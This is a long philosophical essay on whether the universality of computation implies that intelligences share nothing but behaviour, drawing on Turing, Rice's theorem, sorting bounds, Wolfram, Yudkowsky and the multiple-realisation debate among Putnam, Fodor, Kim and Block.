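# Does the universality of computation mean that intelligences share nothing but their behaviour?

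## The question and the ideas behind it

The universality of computation means that one machine, given the right program and enough time and memory, can compute whatever any other computer can. The English mathematician Alan Turing proved the core of this in 1936. Ordinary computers are the practical result, and the same laptop can play chess, run a payroll or forecast the weather, depending on the program.

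Universality also means that there is never only one program for a job. A programmer can reorder a program, pad it, translate it into another language or start again from a different idea, and still get exactly the same output. So if a computer can produce some piece of intelligent behaviour, infinitely many different programs can produce it. One might infer that intelligences have nothing of interest in common beyond their behaviour.

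That inference leads to the deflationary claim that intelligences have no common structure and share only the ability to pass behavioural tests. A common structure is a feature of internal organisation that all members of a class share and that helps explain their behaviour. A behavioural test measures only what a system does in response to inputs, not how it does it.

If the deflationary claim is true, there can be no general theory of intelligence. Researchers could still study the human brain, the crow's, or one particular chess program, but they would have no reason to expect findings about one design to hold for another. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) ask a related question about how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics, and how far they have to be a collection of special-case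 solutions. They ask because the answer would help forecast whether human-level AI will arrive through a conceptual breakthrough or through the slow accumulation of hardware and special-case tricks.

### Turing machines and universal machines

A Turing machine is a simplified model of a clerk who calculates by following rules. It has a tape divided into squares that are each blank or hold one symbol, a head that sits over one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies from a fixed table. The rule gives the symbol to write, the move (one square left, one square right, or none) and the next state.

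*Universality Is Ubiquitous*, a set of lecture slides by the logician Martin Davis, describes a machine with 32 rules that tells whether a number is odd or even. The machine starts on the leftmost digit of a number written on a tape. At each digit, it erases the digit, moves one square right, and goes into state E if the digit was even or state O if it was odd. When it reaches a blank square, it writes 0 if it is in state E or 1 if it is in state O, and stops. With 943 on the tape, the 9 puts it in state O, the 4 in state E and the 3 back in state O, so it writes 1, for odd.

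Those 32 rules are finite text, so someone can encode them on a tape. Turing discovered that a single machine, U, can take such a description of any machine M, together with M's input, and do what M would have done. U finds the rule that fits M's current state and symbol, carries it out on its copy of M's tape, records M's new state, and repeats. Given the 32 rules and the number 943, U prints 1, just as the original machine does, but more slowly. Given the rules of a chess-playing machine, it plays chess, without any change to its own table.

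This was not obvious to people who built computers. Davis quotes Howard Aiken, the designer of the Harvard Mark I, who said in 1956 that if a machine for solving differential equations and a machine for making out department-store bills turned out to have the same basic logic, it would be the most amazing coincidence he had ever encountered. The two machines do have the same basic logic. Davis also points out that a machine needs very few basic operations to be universal, as long as it has unlimited memory.

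No physical machine has unlimited memory, and Turing (1950) allowed for this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that a digital computer can mimic any "discrete state machine" (one that jumps between definite states, like a switch) if it has enough storage and works fast enough. Much of the dispute over the deflationary claim is about how seriously to take those two conditions.

Turing and several others tried to define computation. Alonzo Church, for example, based his definition on pure functions. In *What It Means to Be Turing Complete (Part 2/3)*, the blogger vinidlidoo calls it remarkable that every reasonable definition picked out exactly the same class of functions. That agreement is the main evidence for the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a function is effectively computable if and only if a Turing machine can compute it. "Effectively computable" means that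 someone could work the function out by following fixed rules. It is a thesis and not a theorem because nobody can prove that this informal notion is equal to a formal one, but no one has found a counterexample.

The thesis concerns rule-following procedures and does not settle whether the brain is one. Davis treats that as a separate claim, "the AI hypothesis", which says that the human mind is a function of the brain and that the brain is a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the mind is a function of the brain but denies that the brain is a computer. He argues that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a computer could not prove. Anyone who agrees with Penrose has no reason to accept the inference from universality to the deflationary claim. The rest of the debate is among people who think that a computer could, at least in principle, behave as intelligently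 as a person.

### Turing's test

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he replaced it with a game in his 1950 paper. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

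Read literally, Turing's paper requires the machine to pass for a woman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the rest of the paper and Turing's other writings of the period strongly favour a simpler reading, in which the machine has to pass for a human being. "The Turing test" now usually means this simpler version, a behavioural test in which a judge, conversing by text, tries to tell a machine from a human.

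The typed messages were meant to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, so that a machine would not be penalised for lacking skin or a voice. Within that limit, the interrogator can ask about nearly anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds before giving the sum as 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing may or may not have planted this error, but he says later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The game therefore tests how closely a machine resembles a person, which is not quite the same as competence. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five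 minutes.

Attributing the deflationary claim to Turing would be a mistake. He raised the possibility that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this a very strong objection, and set it aside only because it would not apply to a machine that played the imitation game well. Passing the test is grounds for crediting a system with intelligence, but failing it leaves the question open.

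Turing also thought people made too much of the fact that brains and computers both run on electricity. He called this a "very superficial similarity", because Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century Analytical Engine was a universal computer on paper and would have been entirely mechanical. He advised anyone who wanted real similarities to look for "mathematical analogies of function" rather than shared materials.

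### Same outputs, same method, same parts

Two systems can have the same outputs, the same method or the same physical parts without sharing all three. In the odd-or-even job, a small child with 943 counters can set them out in pairs until one is left over, and say that the number is odd. The child and Davis's machine will give the same answer for every number they both finish, but they have neither method nor parts in common.

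A clerk with a pencil and an eraser could follow Davis's 32 rules. The clerk would be using the same method as the machine, step for step, despite being made of entirely different material. A year later, the child has learned to glance at the last digit, and so gets the same outputs by a new method with nearly the same brain.

Multiple realisation usually means that systems with different builds share a function or capacity, and the example shows that the term covers two situations. The clerk and the machine run the same method on different parts, while the child with the counters reaches the same outputs as the machine by a different method. Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2025), an AI researcher at Google, lists pencil and paper, cogs, silicon chips, a billiard table and a test tube as ways to realise a universal machine. These differ in their parts, so they challenge a theory that ties intelligence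 to brain tissue but not a theory about methods. The deflationary claim requires a more demanding kind of variety, in which the methods also have nothing interesting in common.

A behavioural test cannot directly settle whether intelligences share anything beyond their behaviour, because it measures only outputs. Turing gave the example of computers with a built-in random element, which in effect throw a die. An observer cannot normally tell such a machine from one that bases its choices on the digits of π.

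Whether two procedures use the same method depends on how closely we compare them. Davis's machine reads every digit while the older child reads only the last, so their steps differ. But the machine's state after each digit depends only on that digit, so both procedures rely on the fact that only the last digit matters. Two programs can differ in every instruction and still share a method at this coarser level. If intelligences have a common structure, this is the sort of level where we would expect to find it.

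### Which intelligences?

"Intelligences" is just as hard to define. The philosopher Aaron Sloman coined the phrase "the space of possible minds" for the set of all systems, actual or possible, that would count as minds. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes in this set the minds that have arisen on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every form of artificial intelligence that anyone might build.

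The deflationary claim could be about any of three classes of intelligence, each contained in the one before. The first is every possible intelligence, including any program that produces the right behaviour, however long or slow it is. The second is every intelligence that could run on real hardware. These are subject to resource limits, which are bounds on the time, memory, program length or data a system may use. The third is the intelligences that evolution or training actually produces.

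The odd-or-even job shows why the choice matters. If all possible procedures count, pairing off counters is as good as any other. But for a twenty-digit number, at one pair a second, it would take more than a hundred billion years, so it is ruled out if the procedure has to finish on real hardware. Many different procedures remain, including some that needlessly work out a thousand digits of π before looking at the number. The procedures people actually learn are a narrower class, and most involve just looking at the last digit. In this toy case, the procedures have more in common each time the class shrinks.

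Intelligence may not behave like that, but evolved and trained intelligences are still a subset of all possible ones. Any structure common to every possible intelligence would therefore be common to them too, but a structure they share might be missing from some strange program that nobody could ever run. This makes the deflationary claim, that intelligences share only their behaviour, easiest to defend about all possible intelligences, where a single counterexample is enough to rule out a shared structure. The claim is hardest to defend about the products of evolution and training, which include every intelligence that anyone has examined.

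### Who holds the deflationary claim?

The full claim is a reconstruction. Several authors hold parts of it, but none seems to have stated the premise and conclusion together.

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram comes closest in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He considers learning, adaptation and the handling of abstractions as possible marks of "true intelligence", and argues that each turns up in systems nobody would call intelligent. A fluid that carves a lasting pattern into a solid surface has, in his sense, a memory. He guesses that there is no general notion of intelligence to define, and that any workable definition will stay tied to specific details of human intelligence. His premise, which he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is stronger than universality. It implies, according to the book's section *Intelligence in the Universe*, that brains, fluids and many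 other things all compute at the same level of sophistication, some of them by following extremely simple rules. By 2017 he was putting it more flatly, telling an interviewer in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* that there is "no bright line" between what brains do and the "merely computational".

Wolfram's difficulty is that intelligent systems have so much in common with everything else, including the weather, that nothing distinguishes them. This is not quite the deflationary claim that intelligences share only their behaviour. Wolfram's view also depends on very loose criteria. A groove in a rock can't hold a conversation, and it counts as memory only if any lasting trace does.

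A more recent dispute is less relevant to this question than it sounds. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that he was "just plain incorrect". LeCun argues that human intelligence only looks general. His claim is about the range of tasks people can manage, so someone could agree with him and still think that all intelligences, though narrow, work on shared principles.

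Agüera y Arcas holds the premises more firmly than any other writer discussed here. He takes universality and multiple realisation from Turing and concludes that if intelligence is a matter of function, "imitation is the real thing". The same essay still offers a general account of why intelligence grows, in which animals that live in large groups have to model other minds that are also modelling them.

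The physicist David Deutsch, whose view Agüera y Arcas reports, also accepts that brains are computational, but his conclusion is far from deflationary. He thinks the human brain has evolved a universal reasoning capability that nobody yet understands, and that programmers will not build truly creative AI until someone works out the theory.

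## How the argument from universality runs

At its strongest, the argument for the deflationary claim runs like this:

1. Everything an intelligent system does in response to its inputs is computable, so some program could do the same.
2. A universal computer can run that program, so the behaviour does not depend on any particular kind of body or machine.
3. For any computable behaviour, there are infinitely many programs that produce it.
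4. Those programs have no feature of internal organisation in common that helps explain the behaviour.
5. Any system that behaves intelligently is an intelligence, whichever program it runs.
6. Therefore intelligences share no common structure, only the ability to pass behavioural tests.

The conclusion follows from the five premises. Penrose would reject the first premise. The second is Turing's result about universal machines, and the third is easy to prove. The fifth, that behaviour is the only qualification for intelligence, is a philosophical choice that no theorem requires.

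The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, that the programs which produce a given behaviour have nothing else in common. This doesn't follow from the third premise, that there are infinitely many such programs, though it is easy to assume that it does. There are infinitely many even numbers, for example, and all of them are divisible by two.

The best case for the fourth premise is a challenge. Someone names any feature, such as a stored list of goals, and a programmer tries to write a program that behaves the same way without it. The programmer might scatter the list through memory, encrypt it, or replace it with thousands of separate rules that lead to the same choices. At the extreme, the programmer could replace everything with a lookup table, a program that stores a reply for every possible conversation history. A defender of common structure can answer that a scattered or encrypted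 list is still a list. That answer is much less convincing for the separate rules, and it hardly works for the table.

### Why there are always more programs

Davis's 32-rule machine tells odd numbers from even ones. If we add a thirty-third rule for a state that the machine never enters, the new machine has a different table but gives the same answer for every number. We can keep adding such rules without limit, and each one makes another machine. The general result, which logicians call the padding lemma, is that every computable function has infinitely many programs, and that a mechanical procedure can start from any one of them and list infinitely many others. The useless instructions can even run, as when a program adds one to a spare memory cell a million times and clears the cell before computing its answer.

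In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applies the same trick to minds. He treats a mind as a program that shows intelligence once it has a suitable body, real or virtual. Any program is a string of binary digits, so every mind has its own number. He proves in two ways that there are infinitely many minds. The first proof starts with a mind whose favourite number is N, makes a copy whose favourite number is N + 1, and repeats this forever. The second takes a single design and adds a delay after every step, of one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the second, and so on.

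Both proofs work, but they show that infinitely many programs can differ very little from each other. The first series is one mind with a different answer to one question, and the second is one design at different speeds. Padding always keeps a working program inside the new one, so the padded copies have whatever structure the original had. Padding therefore proves the third premise but doesn't support the fourth.

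Yampolskiy believes that minds also vary in much deeper ways, and he regards the differences between human minds as trivial by comparison. But he defines a mind as an intelligence with a knowledgebase about its environment, and a store of knowledge is a feature of internal organisation. So even in his very large universe of minds, all minds share something besides their behaviour, though only because he defined them that way.

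### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, another result from the theory of computation, can look like better support for the deflationary claim. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) considered programs that list whole numbers, and properties that some of the listable sets have and others lack, such as containing the number 7. He proved that, for any such property, no general procedure can determine for every program whether the set it lists has that property. Textbooks usually state the theorem for programs of every kind: no general procedure can read a program's code and decide whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

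A short proof shows that no checker can decide, for every program, whether it would converse intelligently. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program M eventually stops on any input x. We would write a new program that runs M on x, discards the result, and then runs a program known to converse well. The new program converses well if M stops and never produces a word if M runs forever, so the checker's answer would tell us whether M stops. But no procedure can determine that for every M and x, a result that goes back to Turing's 1936 paper.

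Yampolskiy describes a procedure that would generate every possible mind by going through the whole numbers one at a time and keeping those that encode minds. But by Rice's theorem, no test can identify those numbers in every case. Yampolskiy suggests putting an arbitrary time limit on the test, which guarantees an answer but would miss any mind too slow to be recognized in that time.

Intelligent programs may still have properties in common. The proof assumes that each program either converses well or does not, and shows only that no single procedure can sort them all. Rice added that special methods will exist for particular functions. For example, a reader can prove from Davis's 32 rules that the machine is right about every number.

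The theorem is also about what programs do, whereas a common structure would be a fact about how they are organised. Many facts about a program's organisation are easy to read off its code, such as how many instructions it has or whether it contains a certain command.

Rice's theorem puts one limit on theories of intelligence. They can't identify a structure that all intelligent programs have, that no other programs have, and that a machine could detect in any code. A detector for that structure would also detect intelligence, which the theorem rules out. But a theory could still identify features that every intelligence needs and some unintelligent programs also have, or features that people can recognise only case by case, with some ingenuity.

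### Counting possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, gave an argument in 2008 that bears more directly on the fourth premise. He considered all the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. There are about 2 to the trillionth power such specifications, so a claim that all minds do something has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has that many chances to be true. He therefore advised against saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do.

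But these chances are not independent. Suppose that a mind uses only the first billion bits of its specification and never reads the rest. The other 999 billion bits can be anything, which gives 2 to the power of 999 billion specifications of the same mind. If a generalisation holds for one of them, it holds for all of them, so they count as a single test. Also, most strings of bits will not describe a mind.

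Infinitely many programs can take any number written in ordinary digits and correctly determine whether it is odd or even. Every one of them has to read the last digit, because a program that skipped it would treat 942 and 943 alike and get one of them wrong. This generalisation has no exceptions because it follows from competence at the task. If intelligence is also some kind of competence, then whatever follows from that competence will be true of every intelligent system, however many possible minds there are.

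Yudkowsky anticipated that people could cheat here by declaring that anything which breaks their favourite generalisation isn't a mind. Yampolskiy's knowledgebase is open to this complaint, because he wrote it into the definition. The rule about the last digit avoids it, because the task is defined only by right answers, and the need to read the digit follows from that definition. We would have to build a theory of intelligence in the same way, by first saying what intelligent systems achieve and then showing what they need inside them to achieve it.

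Yudkowsky was criticizing anthropomorphic prediction, in which people guess what an AI would do by imagining what they would do in its place. He was not defending the deflationary claim. He called "What will AIs do?" a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class. Humans do form one, he said, because they share a brain architecture, but two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He wanted people to ask what a particular mind's makeup would cause it to do. Elsewhere he made a bold claim about common structure, arguing that any process that arrives at true beliefs must contain some Bayesian structure. He meant that somewhere in the process, however messy it looks, evidence changes beliefs roughly as probability theory prescribes.

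The size of the space matters less to anyone interested in the minds that will exist. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, reopened Yudkowsky's post for discussion, the commenter stcredzero asked about the AIs that human civilisation could discover or invent in the near term. The set of possible AIs is practically boundless, but the set that people could soon build is much smaller. Counting bit strings doesn't show how varied that smaller set is.

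### Wolfram's stronger view

Wolfram goes further than the argument needs. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple is computationally as sophisticated as the brain. His *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* illustrates this with a spacecraft that reaches a planet covered in swirling patterns. The spacecraft sends a probe, the pattern changes slightly, the spacecraft sends another, and soon there is a sort of conversation. Most people would say this is only physics, but it would also be only physics if the spacecraft came to Earth and exchanged signals with a phone tower or a radio amateur. By Wolfram's principle, the computations here are no more sophisticated than those in the swirls, so nothing "abstractly different" is happening on Earth.

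He therefore takes the saying that the weather has a mind of its own more or less literally, and calls the weather an alien intelligence, though he grants that there is no obvious way to attribute purposes and intentions to it. In a 2003 talk, according to Joho the Blog's *[NKS] Wolfram* (2003), he compared intelligence with life. We recognise life on Earth by its shared ancestry, and he could find no abstract definition that would cover life elsewhere. He thought a definition of intelligence even less likely, because intelligence has no essence beyond a threshold of computational sophistication.

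One objection is that nobody has proved the principle. Wolfram, in *The Validity of the Principle*, admitted that it was far from obvious to most people with a traditional scientific training, and hoped that further discoveries would gradually make it seem obvious. Foundalis, in *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, argued that it is void of content. This seems too harsh, because the principle leads one to expect that some very simple systems will be universal, and mathematicians have proved this for a few. One is Rule 110, in which each cell in a row switches on or off according to its own state and its two neighbours'. But these proofs don't establish that a natural system like the atmosphere is universal.

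A more serious objection applies even if the principle is true. A universal system could carry out any computation if someone set it up with the right program and knew how to read the result. But a laptop running a payroll isn't playing chess, even though it has the same computational powers as a laptop that is. Similarly, a storm might be capable in principle of any computation without forecasting, planning or answering anything. The principle puts the storm and the forecaster in the same class by ignoring what each of them actually does, which is what a theory of intelligence would be about.

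Wolfram has since said something similar. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he writes that there wouldn't be much to talk about if the subject were "computation in general", but that brains do something "distinctly weaker". They turn large amounts of sensory data into a small number of decisions about what to do next. He thinks that for many systems the only general way to find out what will happen is to run every step, which he calls computational irreducibility. But he thinks such systems always contain "pockets of reducibility", where a shortcut exists, and that brains rely on these shortcuts. For instance, you can catch a ball without working out the path of every atom in it.

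He also finds it remarkable that fairly simple artificial neural networks generalise from examples in roughly the way people do. He suggests that "brain-like systems" presumably have universal features. This is only a guess, but it favours common structure, and he is the author who came closest to denying it. In *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025), Wolfram wonders how likely it is that some computational process elsewhere is close enough to us that we would call it an alien species. The question would be pointless if minds had only sophistication in common, because by his own principle the weather already has that.

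### Would simulating a mind explain it?

Some people draw nearly the opposite conclusion from universality, that every mind is open to every other. In 2020, a user called alanf started a thread on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, under the title *the universality of computation and mind design space*. The post was a response to Yudkowsky's warning about putting yourself in an AI's place. A person doesn't have to do that, alanf argued, because he "can simulate that mind with a universal computer". People can carry out the steps of any Turing machine by hand, and they have built computers that do it for them. How, then, could there be an AI that people were unable to understand? (Deutsch holds a more developed view of this kind.)

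One reply was that future AIs are hypothetical, so nobody has their source code to simulate. People cannot predict each other by simulation for similar reasons. They have no complete scan of the other person's brain, no model detailed enough to make use of a scan, and no computer fast enough to run it. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to forecast what AIs will do, but it doesn't address what would happen if we had the code.

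Another commenter took up that case. An executable file is a program in a form that machines can run but people can't easily read. Someone may run one all day without learning how it works, and working through it with pencil and paper might give no more insight. To understand it, they would need the source code, or have to decompile the file (translate it back into something readable) and study the result.

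This reply counts against the deflationary claim as well as against alanf. If only a program's behaviour were of interest, running it would tell you everything you wanted to know. People decompile programs because they want something that the outputs don't give them, though what they find might be peculiar to that one program. On this point, someone in the thread also remarks that "programs have loops" is a good generalisation about programs found in the wild but a terrible description of programs in general.

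Other replies were about capacity. A universal machine has unlimited memory and a person doesn't, and a smaller finite machine cannot emulate a larger one. Much of the brain is also taken up with running the body. Programmers invented high-level languages because people are bad at following low-level instructions. A person following one instruction a second would need almost 32 years to do what a processor running a billion instructions a second does in one second. In another LessWrong thread, *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a commenter argued that a limit on quantity becomes a limit on quality, because it limits the concepts and theories a mind can entertain. Yampolskiy argues mathematically that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some minds have far more, so there are minds that no human could ever fully understand.

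The arguments from capacity are right about simulation, at least for someone working unaided, though pencil and paper extend memory a good deal. They are weaker as arguments about understanding. Yampolskiy's version works only if fully understanding a mind means having a separate state of your own for each of its states, and people don't understand things that way. Someone who knows how a sorting program works knows how it will handle lists far too long to memorise.

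### A test case: sorting

Sorting is a much simpler task than thinking, but it lets us check the step from "infinitely many programs" to "nothing in common". The test case is all the programs that put a list in order by comparing two items at a time to see which is larger, with no other source of information about the order.

Three different items can arrive in six possible orders. Each comparison has two possible answers, so two comparisons can produce at most four patterns of answers, and at least two of the orders must produce the same pattern. If a sorting program stopped there, it would rearrange both orders in the same way and get one of them wrong. So it needs a third comparison in the worst case.

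The same reasoning works for a list of any length. There are n! ways to order n different items (n! means n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), and k comparisons can tell apart at most 2^k of them. A program that always sorts correctly therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and 21 comparisons can tell apart only 2,097,152 of them, so every such program needs at least 22.

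The programs this covers can differ in method, not just in padding. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and slides each into its place, as people do with a hand of cards, and it can need 45 comparisons for ten items. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and then interleaves them, and it never needs more than 25. No program that sorts by comparing items can guarantee fewer than 22, including programs nobody has written yet and programs scrambled beyond recognition. You couldn't discover this from the sorted lists, which are the same whichever method produced them.

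So infinitely many programs, some of them very different, can produce the same behaviour and still share a fact about how they work that explains something about them, in this case why none of them is faster. The third premise of the argument therefore does not imply the fourth. A supporter of the deflationary claim might fairly reply that the shared fact is rather thin, because it sets a minimum amount of work and otherwise leaves insertion sort and merge sort as different as before. The example also doesn't show whether intelligence has any minimum requirements of its own, or whether they would be interesting.

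The bound also depends on the rule that programs may only compare pairs. Suppose the ten items are exam marks, all whole numbers from 0 to 100. A program can set up 101 boxes, put a tally in the right box for each mark, and then read off the boxes in order. It never compares one mark with another, so the minimum of 22 comparisons doesn't apply. If we count programs like this one, correct programs no longer all share that minimum. They still share a weaker feature, because each has to look at every mark, since a mark it skipped could have been anything.

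Whether a class of programs has a common structure therefore depends on the constraints they work under, and the argument from universality includes none. Yampolskiy notes that a mind with infinite resources could solve any problem by brute force, trying every possibility until it found the best one, whereas minds with limited resources have to rely on heuristics, simplifications that give good enough answers. Universality assumes that a program has as much time and memory as it needs, so we can't infer from it which programs would still work if either ran short, or how much those programs would have in common.

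## Whether things built differently can share laws

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about a claim closely related to the deflationary claim, usually with pain as the example instead of intelligence. Nearly all of them accepted multiple realisation but disagreed about what follows from it, in particular whether there can be general laws of pain, thought or perception if the creatures that have them are built differently.

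### One psychology in many bodies

In the 1960s, some philosophers held that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, so that pain, for example, is one particular activity of nerve cells. In 1967 Hilary Putnam pointed out that they would have to find a single physical and chemical state that occurs in every mammal, reptile and octopus in pain, and never in a creature that can't feel pain. He argued that there was no such state.

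He proposed that pain is a functional state, one defined by its causes, its effects and its links to other states, whatever the material. His model was a table of rules like the one for Davis's odd-or-even machine, except that it gives probabilities. For each internal state and set of sensory inputs, it lists the chance of every possible next state and movement. On this view, anything that follows the right table can be in pain, including a machine.

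Jerry Fodor extended Putnam's argument in 1974 to every science above basic physics. A science sorts things into kinds, by which Fodor meant the groupings that appear in its laws. He argued that the kinds in psychology or economics need not match any kind in physics. Money can be metal, paper or a record in a bank's computer, so a law about money is not a law about any one sort of physical thing.

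Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, retells an example of Putnam's that makes it plausible that things built differently can share laws. A rigid round peg one inch across won't go through a square hole with a one-inch diagonal. The shapes and the rigidity explain why, whether the pieces are wood, metal or glass. An account of every particle in one peg and one board would explain more about that pair, including why the board splits if someone hammers the peg, but it wouldn't apply to another pair.

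Putnam and Fodor started from multiple realisation and reached nearly the opposite of the deflationary claim. They thought that creatures with very different bodies could obey the same psychological laws. The peg example shows that things built differently can share a law, though, as Block admits, that law follows mostly from geometry and can be known without examining any pegs. The example doesn't show that psychology has such laws.

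### Kim's two kinds of jade

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim also accepted multiple realisation, but he thought Putnam and Fodor had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, used the example of jade. People once took jade for one mineral, but it is two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose there are records of millions of jade samples, all of them green, and someone discovers that every sample was jadeite. The records are excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but no evidence about nephrite. "Jade is green" therefore combines a well-supported claim about jadeite with an untested claim about nephrite.

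In Block's medical version, ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, each of whom is also a person with "arthritis or lupus". If their cases supported a generalisation about that combined group, doctors would have learned, without examining anyone with lupus, that ibuprofen helps people who have it.

Kim thought that there would be no theory of pain as such, just as there is no science of jade. Experiments might show that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. But this would happen because of how human brains are wired, so the results would give no reason to expect the same of Martians who feel pain with a different sort of brain. There would be separate theories of human, reptile and Martian pain, each based on the creature's physiology.

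Kim says these states all count as pains because they fit "specification H", a pattern of inputs, outputs and connections with other internal states, which tells us when to apply the word "pain". He grants that they may have nothing else in common. If we replace pain with intelligence and specification H with the ability to pass a behavioural test, Kim's conclusion becomes the deflationary claim that intelligences share only that ability. Unlike a behavioural test, though, specification H mentions internal states, so two systems that fit it already have a little organisation in common. Kim didn't think this was enough to support laws.

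Kim is right that if two things differ in whatever produces an effect, finding the effect in one tells us little about the other. But he also considered an objection. Anyone can divide emeralds into African and non-African ones, yet green emeralds from Africa are good evidence that emeralds from elsewhere are green. Kim replied that emeralds are alike in the relevant way, whereas jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, are not. So a difference in build doesn't prevent a shared law unless it affects whatever the law depends on. Kim assumed that the bodies that realise pain do differ in this way, mainly because his opponents had always described them as wildly varied.

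The clerk and the machine that both follow Davis's 32 rules have no materials in common. But if someone finds that each extra digit takes the machine one extra step, it will also take the clerk one extra step, and so will anything else that follows those rules. Kim could fairly say that the clerk's steps and the machine's steps have different physical explanations, but the prediction still holds because it depends on the rules, not the materials. His argument therefore counts against shared laws only where the methods differ as well as the materials, or where the law depends on the materials.

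### Block's answer: there are only so many ways to build a thing

Block's "Disney Principle" is the idea that laws of nature limit the ways of making something that meets a given description. The name refers to Disney films, where teacups think and talk, which real teacups don't have enough structure to do. The limits are loose for simple jobs. An AND gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are on, can be made of cats, mice and cheese. Block expects far tighter limits on anything that thinks. He guesses, for instance, that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think, though he calls this a shot in the dark.

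Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also make things alike, but by themselves they produce only shallow resemblances. Pens, for example, tend not to dissolve in ink, but there is no deep science of pens. Deeper resemblances appear when selection has only a few ways to produce the same result. All eyes have to bring light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it, and few materials are transparent enough for this. Block therefore expects eyes that evolved separately to be alike in general design, and somewhat alike in their materials.

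This gives him a way to sort the findings that should carry over to other creatures from those that shouldn't. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurised planes felt pain in teeth that a dentist had once treated without a local anaesthetic. The expanding air in their sinuses somehow revived the old pain. After losing a hand, some people feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing hand, because the brain areas that receive signals from the cheek and the hand are next to each other. Block concedes that Kim is right about quirks like these, which come from the particular way human bodies realise pain and touch.

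His main example on the other side is a law of generalisation from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Someone who likes an unfamiliar fruit will probably pick a similar one next time, and is less likely to pick one that looks very different. Shepard found that this probability falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the two things in an abstract "psychological space", so that if one unit of distance halves it, two units cut it to a quarter and three to an eighth. The pattern fitted all the data he examined, including how pigeons perceive colour and how people perceive Morse code. He also showed that, given a few simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build the same curve into it. Block expects to find the curve in the next evolved creature anyone tests, and even in an all-purpose artificial one.

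Shepard's law is good evidence against Kim's strongest conclusion, but weaker than it looks. Pigeons and people are both vertebrates with brains made of nerve cells, so they differ less than people and Martians would. The law also describes behaviour, and Shepard's derivation explains why a well-designed creature would generalise in this way, but not how. Someone who holds the deflationary claim could therefore accept both the law and the derivation.

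Block's answer covers only creatures that evolution or design could really produce, so it does not challenge the deflationary claim about the class of every possible intelligence. He sees no reason to believe in a science of all possible perception. He also warns that it is easy to invent an evolutionary reason for almost anything. Pain might grab our attention so that we deal with its cause, for example, but someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better not to notice the pain. Block adds that nobody knows how strong the limits on building a thinker are, so nobody knows how wrong Kim is.

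Block also thinks that Kim and Fodor were both wrong to ask whether pain or perception simply is or isn't a kind. The category of perception is useful for predicting how creatures generalise from one stimulus to another, but not much use for predicting where an amputee will feel a touch. If he is right, "intelligence" could support some generalisations well, others weakly and many not at all.

### Is multiple realisation as common as it seems?

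In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, the philosophers Polger and Shapiro question the premise that Putnam, Fodor and Kim all accepted. They suspect that it seems obvious because people think of the mind as a computer program. The same word processor runs on many kinds of hardware, so people assume the same mind could too.

Polger and Shapiro doubt that this follows. Scientists can usefully describe the brain as computing even if it isn't literally a computer. The stomach also turns an input, food, into an output, but nobody concludes that it is a computer. Even if the brain does compute, it does so as a physical object, whereas a Turing machine with an endless tape is an abstract object, like a number. A real computer is "abstract" only in the sense that people leave out some details when they describe it, as physicists do when they describe a ball rolling down a slope. A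 computation that has to run on parts with physical causes and effects may work in only a few materials.

Some theorists avoid this difficulty by defining computation as something that can happen in many media. Polger and Shapiro reply that this makes the argument circular, because anyone who says that the mind computes in that sense has already said that it is multiply realisable.

They show that nobody should take multiple realisation for granted, but they don't show that it is rare. If it is rare, Kim's argument loses much of its force, because there would be few different kinds of body for psychology to be divided among. The argument from universality would survive, because it requires only possible programs, not creatures that anyone could find or build.

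### Between behaviour and hardware

Much of this dispute treats a mind as having two levels, what it does and what it is made of. David Marr, who studied vision, added a level between them. His computational level covers what a system works out and why, his algorithmic level the steps it follows, and his implementational level the physical parts that carry out those steps. Putnam's octopuses and mammals differ in their physical parts, whereas the deflationary claim is mainly about the steps.

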